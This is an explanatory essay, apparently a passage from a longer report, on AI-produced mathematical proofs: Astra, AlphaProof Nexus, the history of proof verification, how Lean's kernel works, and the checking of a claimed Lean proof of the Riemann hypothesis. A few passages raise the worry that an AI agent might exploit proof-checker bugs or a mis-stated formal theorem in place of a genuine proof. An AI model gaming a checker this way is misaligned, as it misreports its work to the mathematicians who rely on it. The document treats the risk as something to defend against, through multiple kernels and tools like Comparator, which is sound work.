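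OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports a cost of $2,000 for all ten results together. This covers the "total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems", tokens being the small pieces of text by which companies charge for a model. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, a blog post from the same day, read the figure as just under $2,000 for each result, but OpenAI's wording does not support that. The average is about $200 per result, within the $100 to $1,000 that Leech and colleagues estimated for an October result.

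However, OpenAI may not have actually spent $2,000, because it priced the tokens at the public rate for Sol, a different model, and counted only the search for the solutions. Il Foglio's *What can we learn from Astra’s results on the ten maths problems?* (2026) notes that the figure omits failed attempts and the human work of selecting problems. *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs* adds that it also excludes the cost of developing Astra. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged the company had tried other major problems without success, but OpenAI did not say how many, so readers cannot calculate a success rate for the August release.

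Astra also differs from AlphaProof Nexus in when it used Lean. Astra found the arguments, people turned them into manuscripts with its help, and only then did the model translate each one into Lean. DeepMind's search depended on repeated checking in Lean, whereas Lean's documented role in OpenAI's ten results was to confirm proofs that already existed. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it also used Lean in training or during the search.

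### What people contributed

In both cases, people chose the problems, at least in part. DeepMind's Erdős run depended on Bloom's catalogue and on the contributors who had translated the problems into Lean. Gergely Bérczi of Aarhus University, the first research mathematician to use the system, identified suitable problems, validated its solutions and helped write readable versions of the proofs. Specialists on the team also compared each solved Lean statement with the original question. The system first proved problem 125 under a different notion of density, and the ambiguity in the problem's wording came to light only afterwards.

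In DeepMind's collaborations with mathematicians, people did more. In two cases, AI produced the proofs, but people decided what the system should look for. The first was Problem 57 on a list by the Oxford mathematician Ben Green, which is whether two families of functions are the same. AlphaProof Nexus settled it for functions with real values, but Green explained that he had meant complex ones. A numerical search then suggested a counterexample, the researchers wrote the claim in Lean, and the system proved it. The second was an optimisation problem, in which the researchers marked the schedule of step sizes as something the system could change, and it found a schedule that gave a better guarantee.

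People and AI systems divided the work differently on an Erdős problem in January. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro supplied an informal argument and Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, turned it into a Lean proof. Kevin Barreto announced the first version, and Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle again to simplify the final one. The write-up's author then used ChatGPT to extract a proof that people could read. The models produced the mathematics, and people passed it from one model to the next and recognised that they had a proof.

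OpenAI says that its system produced all the mathematical arguments in the August results and that people working with it prepared the manuscripts. It did not publish the prompts for these results or for most of the October ones. In *Two critical updates re: Astra and mathematics*, Marcus suspects that the decisive idea may have been a human's choice of what to try. He points out that Alpöge soon replicated part of the release. The replication suggests that Astra was not uniquely capable, but it is little evidence about human hints, since anyone repeating a result already knows that a model can solve the problem.

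### Is it brute force?

In the strict sense, brute force means trying every possibility without judging which are promising. AlphaProof Nexus could not have worked that way, because there are too many possibilities. An argument of ten steps with ten options at each step has ten billion versions, and most proofs are far longer. DeepMind stopped after 3,000 sessions per problem, each with at most 90 edits, so the language model could make at most 270,000 edits per problem.

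The comparisons between versions are also evidence against the description. Neither AlphaProof searching on its own nor the simple loop with smaller Gemini models solved any of the nine Erdős problems, but the same loop with Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all nine. A proof checker and many attempts were therefore not enough without a model that made good suggestions. DeepMind also instructed its rating model to penalise drafts that relied on "brute force" computation.

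The elaborate machinery helped less than its designers had expected. It cut costs by a factor of two to five on two of the harder problems, but the simple loop was cheaper on most of the others. This comparison favours the elaborate version, because DeepMind tested only problems that version had already solved. Adamczewski later ran newer models in an even simpler loop on the OEIS conjectures, and the best of them solved more than three times as many as AlphaProof Nexus had. Access to 476,000 mathematics papers made no difference. The test cannot separate the effect of the newer models from that of the simpler loop, but it does show that a strong model needs little machinery around it.

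"Brute force" better describes how the companies use these systems. They try hundreds or thousands of problems, run many attempts at each and keep what passes, which one mathematician could not do in a career. In Adamczewski's tests, spending ten times as much on each conjecture raised the share solved by about ten percentage points.

The finished proofs contain ideas that people can use. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, cite two later papers that use the mechanism of Astra's proof about non-sofic groups to construct new examples. In the results on the permanent, by contrast, they found established general tools and new constructions that made those tools effective, which resembles much human research. It is harder to judge how Astra arrived at either set of results. OpenAI released a narrative of the model's thinking for each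 result, but a model reconstructed these narratives from unpublished reasoning records, so nobody outside the company can count the failed attempts.

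## How did mathematicians decide that a proof was right before AI?

*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) points out that before AI, other experts usually needed months to check an important proof after its announcement. According to *How do mathematicians verify a proof?* (Gibbons, 2026), a paper has to show that a statement is true, but it also contains exposition, which takes readers through the argument and explains why it works. At a minimum, mathematicians expect authors to understand their own arguments.

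By Gibbons's account, Alpöge's Riemann proof broke with this custom in both timing and form. Mathematicians normally double-check a high-profile result at length before making it public. Alessandro Masullo, who had written a proposed proof without AI, expected to spend another year doing so. Gibbons says it was unusual for Alpöge not to wait longer, whatever his reason. He also published code without an explanation. The code worked when people ran it, but she thinks a person would need years to find out what the AI did, why it worked and how it connects to existing mathematics. According to Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, there was also an AI-generated prose draft of 250,000 pages, but Alpöge thought it would be wrong to dump such "slop" on other mathematicians.

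In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede want to reserve the word "proof" for arguments that people can share and understand, but they grant that the proofs mathematicians write are often incomplete, rest on unstated assumptions and contain small mistakes. Readers fill the gaps with knowledge shared in their field.

### From the blackboard to the textbook

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, by the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), gives the best-known description of how a proof gains acceptance. The stages it describes are still recognisable, although mathematicians now post their drafts online as preprints instead of mailing them to colleagues.

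Authors check their own work first, looking for slips such as a missing case or a theorem applied where its conditions don't hold. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) explains that even a tiny error can invalidate a proof that seemed complete. Authors can miss such errors because people tend to read what they meant to write. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood, two of the leading mathematicians of their time, presented their first joint result to the London Mathematical Society in June 1911 but never published it because they later discovered that the proof was wrong.

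Next the author explains the proof to a trusted colleague. An experienced listener may notice within minutes that the argument would also prove something known to be false, or that it relies on a method that has failed before. Such conversations catch a bad strategy more reliably than an error in a detail. In a seminar the audience is larger and includes people from neighbouring fields, who ask about steps that specialists take for granted. But nobody can follow a fifty-page calculation from a blackboard, so mistakes in long calculations usually go unnoticed.

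A preprint reaches everyone who works on related questions, some of whom may have results that conflict with it. De Millo and colleagues describe an American and a Japanese group of topologists who announced contradictory results about the same object. The contradiction showed that there was an error, so the groups exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's, though each had every reason to look for one. A third group then produced another proof that agreed with the American result, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider.

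Journals then ask referees, usually a few specialists, to check the paper in detail. This stage is the most likely to expose a gap deep inside a technical argument. Plus' *Proof assistants part 1* points out that a group this small can miss mistakes, and that there are too few people to check every paper that runs to several hundred pages. Refereeing is also newer than most researchers think, according to Retraction Watch's *The surprising (and brief) history of peer review as we know it* (2026), an interview with the historian Melinda Baldwin. The "centuries-old process" in the headline of Gibbons's article describes mathematicians arguing over each other's proofs better than it describes journals appointing referees.

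After a theorem is published, other mathematicians start to use it. They rarely derive a new result from the axioms, and instead reduce it to results that their colleagues have already accepted, as the number theorist Andrew Granville explains in *Proofs* (2023). If a published theorem is false, something built on it may eventually contradict another result, and people go back to look for the cause. Using a theorem can also expose a faulty definition. Leonhard Euler found in the 1750s that the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a solid satisfy V − E + F = 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But for a solid shaped like a picture frame, V − E + F = 0. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, note that mathematicians needed another hundred years of counterexamples and debate to define exactly which solids the formula covers.

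However, reusing a theorem may not expose a flawed proof if the theorem is true. A true theorem never leads to a contradiction, so mathematicians can build on it for decades without learning that nobody has proved it.

Mistakes in proofs may be less dangerous than they sound. The mathematician Mike Shulman once explained on the question-and-answer site MathOverflow why mathematics doesn't collapse even though people often make mistakes. He argued that people usually prove a theorem by arriving at a new idea, and that the idea is usually right even when the first proof that uses it is wrong. He added that he would expect a collapse if computers searched mindlessly for proofs and sometimes got them wrong. Three days after the October release, theHigherGeometer (2026) reposted the passage.

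### Fermat's last theorem

According to Fermat's last theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles worked on it for seven years in almost complete isolation, as Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* recounts, so he had few of the casual conversations that usually come early. He announced a proof in a series of lectures in Cambridge in June 1993, to applause, champagne and newspaper headlines.

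The error emerged during peer review. Nick Katz, a colleague of Wiles at Princeton and one of the referees, kept asking him to justify one step, and by the autumn it was clear that Wiles could not. Katz had sat through a private course earlier that year in which Wiles presented much of this material, but had not noticed the gap. Evidently it helped that, as a referee, he was reading line by line and could demand an answer.

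In September 1994 Wiles found a way round the gap, with help from his former student Richard Taylor, by returning to an approach he had abandoned. The proof was published in 1995. The case fits Shulman's explanation well, since most of the original argument survived.

### The four colour theorem

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Mathematicians accepted it for 11 years, until Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. Kempe took a connected patch of, say, red and green countries and swapped the two colours throughout it, which never gives two neighbours the same colour. At one point he made two such swaps at once. Each is safe alone, but Heawood drew a map on which the two together give neighbouring countries the same colour.

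Kempe's idea remained useful after his proof failed. Heawood used it to show that five colours are always enough, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken relied on it in 1976 when they proved the four colour theorem with the help of a computer. They reduced the problem to more than a thousand arrangements of countries, which the computer checked one by one in over a thousand hours.

No referee could repeat the computer's part of the proof of the four color theorem by hand. The rest was not much easier to check, since it contained hundreds of pages of intricate case analysis. In the 1990s four mathematicians tried to verify the whole proof, but they soon gave up and built a simpler one, which also needed a computer. By 2005 Georges Gonthier had translated a proof of the theorem, including the computer's part, into a proof assistant called Coq. Mathematicians had mostly accepted the theorem long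 before then, without waiting for someone to read the whole proof.

### The Kepler conjecture

Johannes Kepler suggested in 1611 that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the one grocers use for oranges, which fills about 74 per cent of the space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, made up of about 250 pages of text and a very large amount of computer calculation. The journal *Annals of Mathematics* appointed a panel of about a dozen referees to check it.

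The referees worked on it for years and ran out of energy. They reported that they were 99 per cent certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the calculations. The journal published the paper in 2005 anyway. Hales was not satisfied with 99 per cent. According to Scientific American's *Thinking about How and Why We Prove*, he spent more than a decade on a formal proof, which he and a large team completed in 2014.

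The figure of 99 per cent was a judgement, as nobody has a sample of comparable proofs from which to calculate one. It did reflect a real limit on refereeing. The panel had found no fatal mistake, but in work of this size that was little evidence that the parts its members had been unable to check were correct.

### The abc conjecture

Take two whole numbers with no common factor, such as 5 and 27, and their sum, 32. The primes that divide any of the three are 2, 3 and 5, whose product is 30. Here the sum is larger than the product of the primes, which is unusual. The abc conjecture says, roughly, that the sum can exceed that product by a substantial margin only finitely many times. (The precise version raises the product to any fixed power above 1.)

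Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University announced a proof in 2012. It was more than 500 pages long and used a theory of his own that almost nobody else could follow, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Mathematical Proof Is a Social Compact* (2023). In 2018 Peter Scholze, who won a Fields Medal that year, and Jakob Stix spent a week discussing it with Mochizuki in Kyoto. They concluded that one essential inequality had no valid proof. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood his theory. A journal of his own institute published the papers in 2021. Mochizuki was its chief editor but took no part in the decision. Publication did not persuade most number theorists elsewhere.

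So the stages led to different verdicts, and mathematicians had no higher authority to appeal to. A proof assistant could help with such a disagreement because its users would have to write out the proof of the disputed inequality step by step. But they would first have to agree on how to define Mochizuki's objects.

### Does a proof get its authority from its readers?

De Millo and colleagues used this kind of history to argue against computer scientists who hoped to make software reliable by formally proving programs correct. They pointed out that Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had shown in *Principia Mathematica* that ordinary proofs can in principle be reduced to formal logic, but had barely got beyond arithmetic in three volumes. Working mathematicians therefore write arguments addressed to other people instead.

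Such an argument can easily be wrong. In 1945 the number theorist Hans Rademacher thought he had settled the Riemann hypothesis, and *Time* magazine announced it. De Millo and colleagues argued that other mathematicians correct such errors as they restate a proof in their own terms, generalise it, connect it with other fields and use it, and that a theorem that survives this process deserves to be believed. Gauss alone found at least half a dozen proofs of one famous law about square numbers.

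They argued that a formal verification cannot go through any of it. Such a verification is long and shallow, and nobody will ever read it, so people must believe it either blindly or not at all. They also thought fully automatic verification was out of the question.

The paper had immediate practical appeal. Pomerantz, in a *Letter to the Editor* of the same journal, wrote that as a manager in business computing he now understood why he should not look for formal proofs of his programs. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who also sent a *Letter to the Editor* in 1979, has since credited the paper with some excellent observations but complains that it offered a false choice between sensible engineers who ignore verification and naive enthusiasts who expect everything from it. Forty years later people were still objecting to the tone. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, reports that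 an editor wanted to include the paper in a collection of classics and that a colleague of the editor had accused it of polemical overreach.

Working systems are stronger evidence against the argument of De Millo and colleagues. In *On Proofs, Programs, and Houses*, Recto (2020) cites CompCert, a compiler, and seL4, the core of an operating system, both of which have machine-checked proofs of correctness. He still thinks De Millo and colleagues were right that success with toy programs does not simply carry over to real ones. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had formally proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. In *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) observes that demand for verification has grown too, because AI agents now write programs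 that nobody fully understands.

The argument also doesn't show that only readers can correct errors in mathematics. Readers have historically corrected most of them, but people in 1979 had hardly any way to try the alternative on difficult theorems.

### The argument after the Riemann proof

The prediction about length and automation has failed. De Millo and colleagues quoted an estimate that a formal proof of one of Srinivasa Ramanujan's conjectures would take about 2,000 pages, as a reason not to attempt such proofs. At 50 lines to a page, Alpöge's 17 million lines of Lean would fill 340,000 pages. They also wrote that an automatic verifier would never return "VERIFIED" for any large real program. On 18 November 2026, two days before Alpöge released his proof, DeMillo and Lipton extended this claim to mathematics, predicting that for truly interesting theorems formal provers "will always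 report *FAILED*".

The link between reading and belief has weakened as well. McBurnett points out in *After the heroes* (2026) that the Lean community endorsed Alpöge's proof although nobody has read all the code. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results checked in Lean but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". Most mathematicians who cite Wiles are also appealing to authority, since few of them have worked through his proof and the rest trust the people who did. With Lean, they trust a program that many people have examined and used, so the process is still social, but much of it now concerns the software.

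Shulman's reassurance applies less clearly to AI. If a model writes a proof in prose and no person understands it, readers cannot assume that a sound idea lies behind a faulty step. Machine-checking removes most of that risk, but OpenAI supplied Lean code for only 162 of the 722 manuscripts in its October release, by DeMillo and Lipton's count. The old reason for tolerating small mistakes may not hold for the other 560. However, the models are not searching mindlessly, and people have already reused some of their ideas.

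DeMillo and Lipton go further and argue that an unreadable machine proof does not function as a proof. They challenge the AI companies to pick one important result and have a representative explain it and take questions at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society. The society accepts all reasonable abstracts for such talks, so acceptance would not certify the result. The talk would be a good test of whether anyone understands the result but a poor test of whether it is true, because a speaker's failure to explain the Riemann proof would give the audience no reason to doubt the theorem.

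One premise from 1979 has held up well. People state a problem informally, a computer needs it in formal language, and no formal method can guarantee that the translation is faithful. The mix-up over real and complex functions in Green's Problem 57 was an example of this difficulty. Specialists could quickly compare the Lean version of the Riemann hypothesis with the original, because the statement is short and has been standard for generations. If a conjecture's statement depends on many specialised definitions, the comparison may take an expert days.

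## What does a computer-checked proof settle?

When Lean accepts a proof, it has checked that a statement written in Lean's language follows from a handful of axioms. People still have to read the statement to judge whether it is the one mathematicians had in mind. For the Riemann hypothesis, computers took about a day to check 17 million lines of code, and the statement people had to read fits on two lines.

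### How Lean checks a proof

This is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

In the top line, p and q are statements and h is an assumed proof of "p and q" (∧ means "and"). The claim, after the last colon, is "q and p". The line below is the proof, which puts the two halves of h in the opposite order.

Programming languages sort data into types, such as numbers and text, so that a program cannot divide a word by 7. Lean also treats a statement as a type, and a proof as a term, or expression, of that type. The kernel, the small part of Lean that accepts or rejects proofs, works out the term's type and compares it with the claim. Here h has the type p ∧ q, so h.2 has the type q, h.1 has the type p, and the pair ⟨h.2, h.1⟩ has the type q ∧ p, as claimed. The pair ⟨h.1, h.2⟩ would have the type p ∧ q, and Lean would report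 a mismatch.

To prove a claim about every whole number n, one needs a function that takes any n and returns a proof for that n. People rarely write such functions out in full. A short example on Lean's website uses two commands instead to prove that the factorial n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n) is always positive. The command `induction` splits the claim into two parts, that 0! is positive and that (n + 1)! is positive whenever n! is. The command `grind` then searches for a proof of each part. Both commands may contain bugs, but they only build a term, which the kernel then checks. The kernel checks every term the same way, whether the proof was written by a person, a search program or a language model. Mathematicians can therefore accept a proof from an AI system without trusting how the system reasons.

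Lean has three standard axioms. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any nonempty collection. `Quot.sound` lets different objects count as one, just as 1/2 and 2/4 are the same fraction.

The placeholder "sorry", which let DeepMind's unfinished drafts compile, in effect adds an axiom from which anything follows. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and the list shows whether any of the supporting code uses "sorry".

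If the axioms contradicted each other, Lean could prove anything. Earlier work by Werner and Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory is consistent with the added assumption that there are infinitely many "inaccessible" cardinals. These are infinite sizes so large that the standard axioms cannot prove they exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) also showed that Lean and this extended set theory prove the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers.

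If Lean's kernel has correctly checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the hypothesis can be false only if Lean's logic contradicts itself. If the hypothesis were false, the error in the estimated count of primes would exceed its bound at some particular number, and a long enough calculation would confirm this. Lean could check that calculation too, and would then have proved both the hypothesis and its negation.

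### What people still have to check

On 12 November, eight days before the Riemann proof, Buzzard explained on his blog how to read the claim that a theorem has a Lean proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) is built around four questions, starting with whether the Lean statement matches the informal one. His example is a line that looks like Fermat's last theorem:

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

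The symbol ∀ means "for every", and ℕ stands for the whole numbers from 0 upwards. The statement is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still compiles it because it is well-formed. This slip would do little harm, since nobody could complete a proof. Slips that make a statement easier than the original are dangerous, because the faulty statement can then be proved.

A mismatch can also be much larger than a missing condition. Buzzard counts 290 theorems in the October release that come with some Lean code, well above DeMillo and Lipton's figure of 162 manuscripts. For about 38 of the 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard suspects it published before some of the translations were finished. A reader who saw only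 that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily be misled.

Definitions are harder to check than statements. Mathlib does not yet contain everything needed to state the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, and one attempt to state it takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the building blocks of all finite symmetries. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence because a wrongly defined group would probably make the classification false, but a careful reading would be stronger evidence.

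Extra axioms are easier to find, but someone has to look for them. MathWorld, an online encyclopaedia, describes an AI-assisted 2026 result by Knausgård that more than 67 per cent of the zeta function's zeros lie on the centre line and are "simple", meaning that no two coincide. The Lean code adds three axioms that state the results of outside computations. Lean did not verify those computations, so the result is only as reliable as the programs that ran them.

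Someone could also write code to deceive. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the user. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group and recommends checking that group with a tool named Comparator. People first write a short challenge file containing the statement to be proved, with "sorry" in place of the proof. Comparator then tests whether the submitted code proves exactly that statement, using only permitted axioms.

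### Mathlib's Riemann hypothesis, clause by clause

Mathlib has contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis since well before anyone had a proof. Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations*, a page in a collection of formal conjectures, identifies it with the Clay Institute's prize problem. The statement has five clauses, given here first in Lean and then in words:

- `∀ (s : ℂ)`: for every complex number s,
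- `riemannZeta s = 0`: if the zeta function equals zero at s,
- `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)`: and s is not −2, −4, −6 or any later number in that series,
- `s ≠ 1`: and s is not 1,
- `s.re = 1 / 2`: then the real part of s is 1/2, which puts s on the centre line of the strip.

The numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on are the "trivial" zeros, the well-understood family outside the strip. The statement would be false without the clause that excludes them, since zeta equals zero at −2 and the real part of −2 is not 1/2. The formula has n + 1 because n starts at 0. Writing −2 * n by mistake would also exclude the point 0, but the resulting statement would be equivalent, because zeta equals −1/2 there.

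A different slip, in a single letter, would make the statement trivial. If the clause had ℂ, the complex numbers, in place of ℕ, it would exclude every s that equals −2(n + 1) for some complex number n. Every s does, since n can be −s/2 − 1. The statement would then be true because there would be no zeros left for it to describe. A beginner could prove it in a few lines, and every checker would rightly accept the proof.

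*Formalizing Zeta and L-Functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes how Loeffler first announced a statement without the clause s ≠ 1. At s = 1 the sum that defines zeta becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which grows without limit, so zeta has no value there. But functions that are undefined at some points are inconvenient to work with in Lean, so Mathlib assigns them arbitrary "junk values" at those points. Division by zero, for example, gives 0. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that nobody knew what value Mathlib gave zeta at 1. Nobody had chosen that value, which came from a division by zero earlier in the definition. If it had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero off the line, and the formal statement would have been trivially false.

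Loeffler and Stoll found, after what they call a delicate computation, that the value is (γ − ln 4π)/2, where γ is a constant of about 0.577. This is about −0.98, so the first version had been correct by luck. They warned that an AI system might exploit such an oversight, and that people could then believe a famous conjecture was settled when the system had only settled a corner case.

The definition of `riemannZeta` has to be right as well. Mathlib defines it through an integral that looks nothing like the usual sum, but Mathlib also contains proofs that the function has the expected properties, including Leonhard Euler's formula 1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + 1/4² + … = π²/6. Two of those properties are enough to identify the function, because only one function agrees with the usual sum wherever that sum converges and is smooth, in the sense used for complex numbers, everywhere except at 1. Anyone who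 knows some complex analysis can therefore be sure of the definition without following how Loeffler and Stoll built it.

### How people checked the Riemann proof

In his four-page note of 20 November, Alpöge traces the argument to a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude had been working on the pieces since early October. He chose the general direction, but McBurnett quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The first theorem in the unpublished 250,000-page draft began with the observation that a real number other than 1/2 is either larger or smaller than 1/2.

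In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, Maier (2026) points out that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and almost all of these claims are wrong. Experts ignore most of them because finding the mistake takes time. But anyone with a large enough computer could immediately start testing a proof written in Lean.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did so on the day of the announcement with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The results in Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, include these:

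| Check on 20 November | Result | Finished (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | no errors | 16:43 |
| Recheck every file with Lean's kernel | no rejections | about 18:17 |
| Check the whole proof with nanoda, a separate kernel | accepted, after 28 minutes | 19:05 |
| Check it with con-leche, another kernel | accepted, after just over 3 minutes | 21:19 |
| Check every file with lean4lean, a third separate kernel | no rejections | about 21:55 |

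The theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean4lean at first reached its step limit on five files, but it accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. The version of con-leche that came with Lean gave no result because it did not support one kind of definition in the proof, so he used a newer version.

*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, an interactive map of the code, shows that two short files contain the whole claim and the other 175,185 only support it, so nobody had to read them all to learn what they prove. One of the two proves Mathlib's own statement, which has the clauses above. The other states further results, including the generalised hypothesis for a family known as Dirichlet L-functions.

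By the early afternoon of 21 November, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same result. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) then went through Buzzard's four questions one by one and certified both the statement and the proof as correct, which makes the Riemann hypothesis a theorem. Two separate tools had confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. The checkers worked on a copy of the proof exported as a plain data file, so that no hidden code in the original could interfere with them. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished his own check the same day, also without errors, as he reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

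A much shorter proof followed on 25 November. Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, rewrote the code into a readable edition of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000. Both prove the same five theorems as the original. At 50 lines to a page, the compact edition would fill about 1,500 pages, fewer than the 2,000 that De Millo and colleagues once quoted to argue that formal proofs of deep theorems were hopeless. Rubinstein ran the compact edition through six kernels, two of them versions of Lean's own, and all six had accepted it after five hours.

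### Who checks the checker?

DeMillo and Lipton name three fatal weaknesses of automated proof: problems are hard to state formally, proofs that nobody reads are of doubtful use, and checking leads to a "regress". A checker is a program, and programs have bugs. If someone proves the checker correct, another program has to check that proof, and so on without end.

Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people had found very few serious bugs in Lean's kernel over many years, until AI models became good at finding them in 2026. There was a short spike of discoveries that summer, in Lean's kernel and in the other checkers. Some people began to wonder whether an AI agent told to prove a hard theorem might look for a bug to exploit instead. Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being asked.

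He responded by creating con-leche with Claude. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) describes it as the first Lean kernel written in Lean with a proof of its own consistency. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts holds in a model built from sets, so con-leche cannot accept a false statement unless set theory is inconsistent. Lean's official kernel checked this proof, so trust in con-leche still depends on trust in another kernel. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also contain a bug. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and proved that the translation follows the same procedure.

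DeMillo and Lipton are right that no chain of checks reaches absolute certainty, but the remaining doubt about the Riemann proof is very small. Several kernels, written by different people in different languages, would all have to accept the same invalid step. Claude wrote both the proof and one of its checkers, con-leche, which is a little uncomfortable, though nanoda and lean4lean are older and don't share its origin. The shorter version of the proof also reduces the doubt, because a proof that passed only because of an obscure bug would probably have failed the checks once it was rewritten at less than half a per cent of its original length.

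Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, concludes that Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had failed. It is also possible that they all worked but the statement they checked means something other than intended. However, experts have carefully reviewed the two lines of that statement and already repaired its one weak spot.

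### Is a correct formal proof enough?

Nesterov's essay on whether AI can truly prove anything, written seven weeks before the Riemann proof, starts with computer programs. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church formally defined what a computer can calculate, and hardly anyone doubts that their definition captures the informal idea of a step-by-step method. Yet today's AI consists of programs that satisfy the definition and that nobody understands. A neural network can beat a chess grandmaster, but no one can look at the tables of numbers inside it and explain what it has learned about chess. Programmers, who think of a program as something that runs, have mostly accepted this.

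Mathematicians adopted Hilbert's formal definition of proof at about the same time, which let them boast that theirs was the only field with completely objective truth. Nesterov calls this "a convenient lie", because as far as he knows nobody has ever submitted an article whose proofs strictly follow Hilbert's system. He ends by proposing to call results that a computer can verify but people cannot understand "simply correct", and to call only results that people understand "mathematically proved" (summarised in Spanish in Alonso, 2026, *Reseña de «Can AI truly prove anything?»*). Nesterov fears that mathematicians who put AI's efficiency ahead of understanding could lose mathematical thinking for good.

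On this usage the Riemann hypothesis is correct but not yet proved. Nesterov's distinction is useful, but his wording has odd results. A theorem would become proved when somebody first understood its proof, though the argument had not changed, and it might stop being proved when the last person who understood it died. His point about Hilbert also supports the use of Lean. If the trouble with ordinary papers is that they never meet the formal definition, a Lean proof comes far closer to meeting it than anything in a journal.

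Defenders of formal proof can say that a kernel is stricter than any referee. A referee may fill a gap with what the author probably meant, or run out of energy. The panel that ended up 99 per cent certain of the Kepler conjecture ran out of energy. In the Riemann proof, con-leche checked every one of almost 1.5 million definitions and theorems. A sign error has since invalidated three papers from the October release, none of which came with Lean code. A kernel catches such errors even when a tired reader would miss them. But referees can also notice that a theorem is well known or ask the author to explain a step, which no kernel can do.

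De Toffoli and Duede see a problem with the kind of reason a formal proof gives for believing a theorem. A traditional proof lets people believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle they can go through every step alone. Friedman, the postdoctoral fellow who described his belief in Lean-checked results as an appeal to authority, applies this standard to himself in Proofs and Prompts. He says that, strictly speaking, he does not know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

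The Riemann proof meets part of this standard. Anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory and 70 gigabytes of disk space can repeat the check from Sutherland's files without having to believe Alpöge or Anthropic, but they do have to trust the software. Cutts compares the change to astronomy, saying that mathematicians used to be both telescope and astronomer, and that AI is separating the two. Running a proof checker is much closer to relying on a telescope, which other people have tested and the astronomer can test again, than to taking a stranger's word.

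### Knowing that it is true and knowing why

Section one's proof that n² + n + 41 is always odd also shows why, because it uses the fact that one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. A program could prove the same result by working through the odd and even cases, and whoever ran it would be just as certain without having noticed anything about neighbours. The reason is easy to recover afterwards for such a small theorem, but with the Riemann hypothesis it may take years. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

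The day after the announcement, Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide, written with several AI models, in which he tries to explain the proof for the zeta function in the language of classical number theory. A day later it had grown to 265 pages. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, and two estimates that it proves from published theorems. The main inequality rests on thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which the guide proves outright. Lean has confirmed the theorem that depends on them, but nobody has yet written an explanation of why they hold that a number theorist could follow from beginning to end.

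## Who will read and check hundreds of AI papers?

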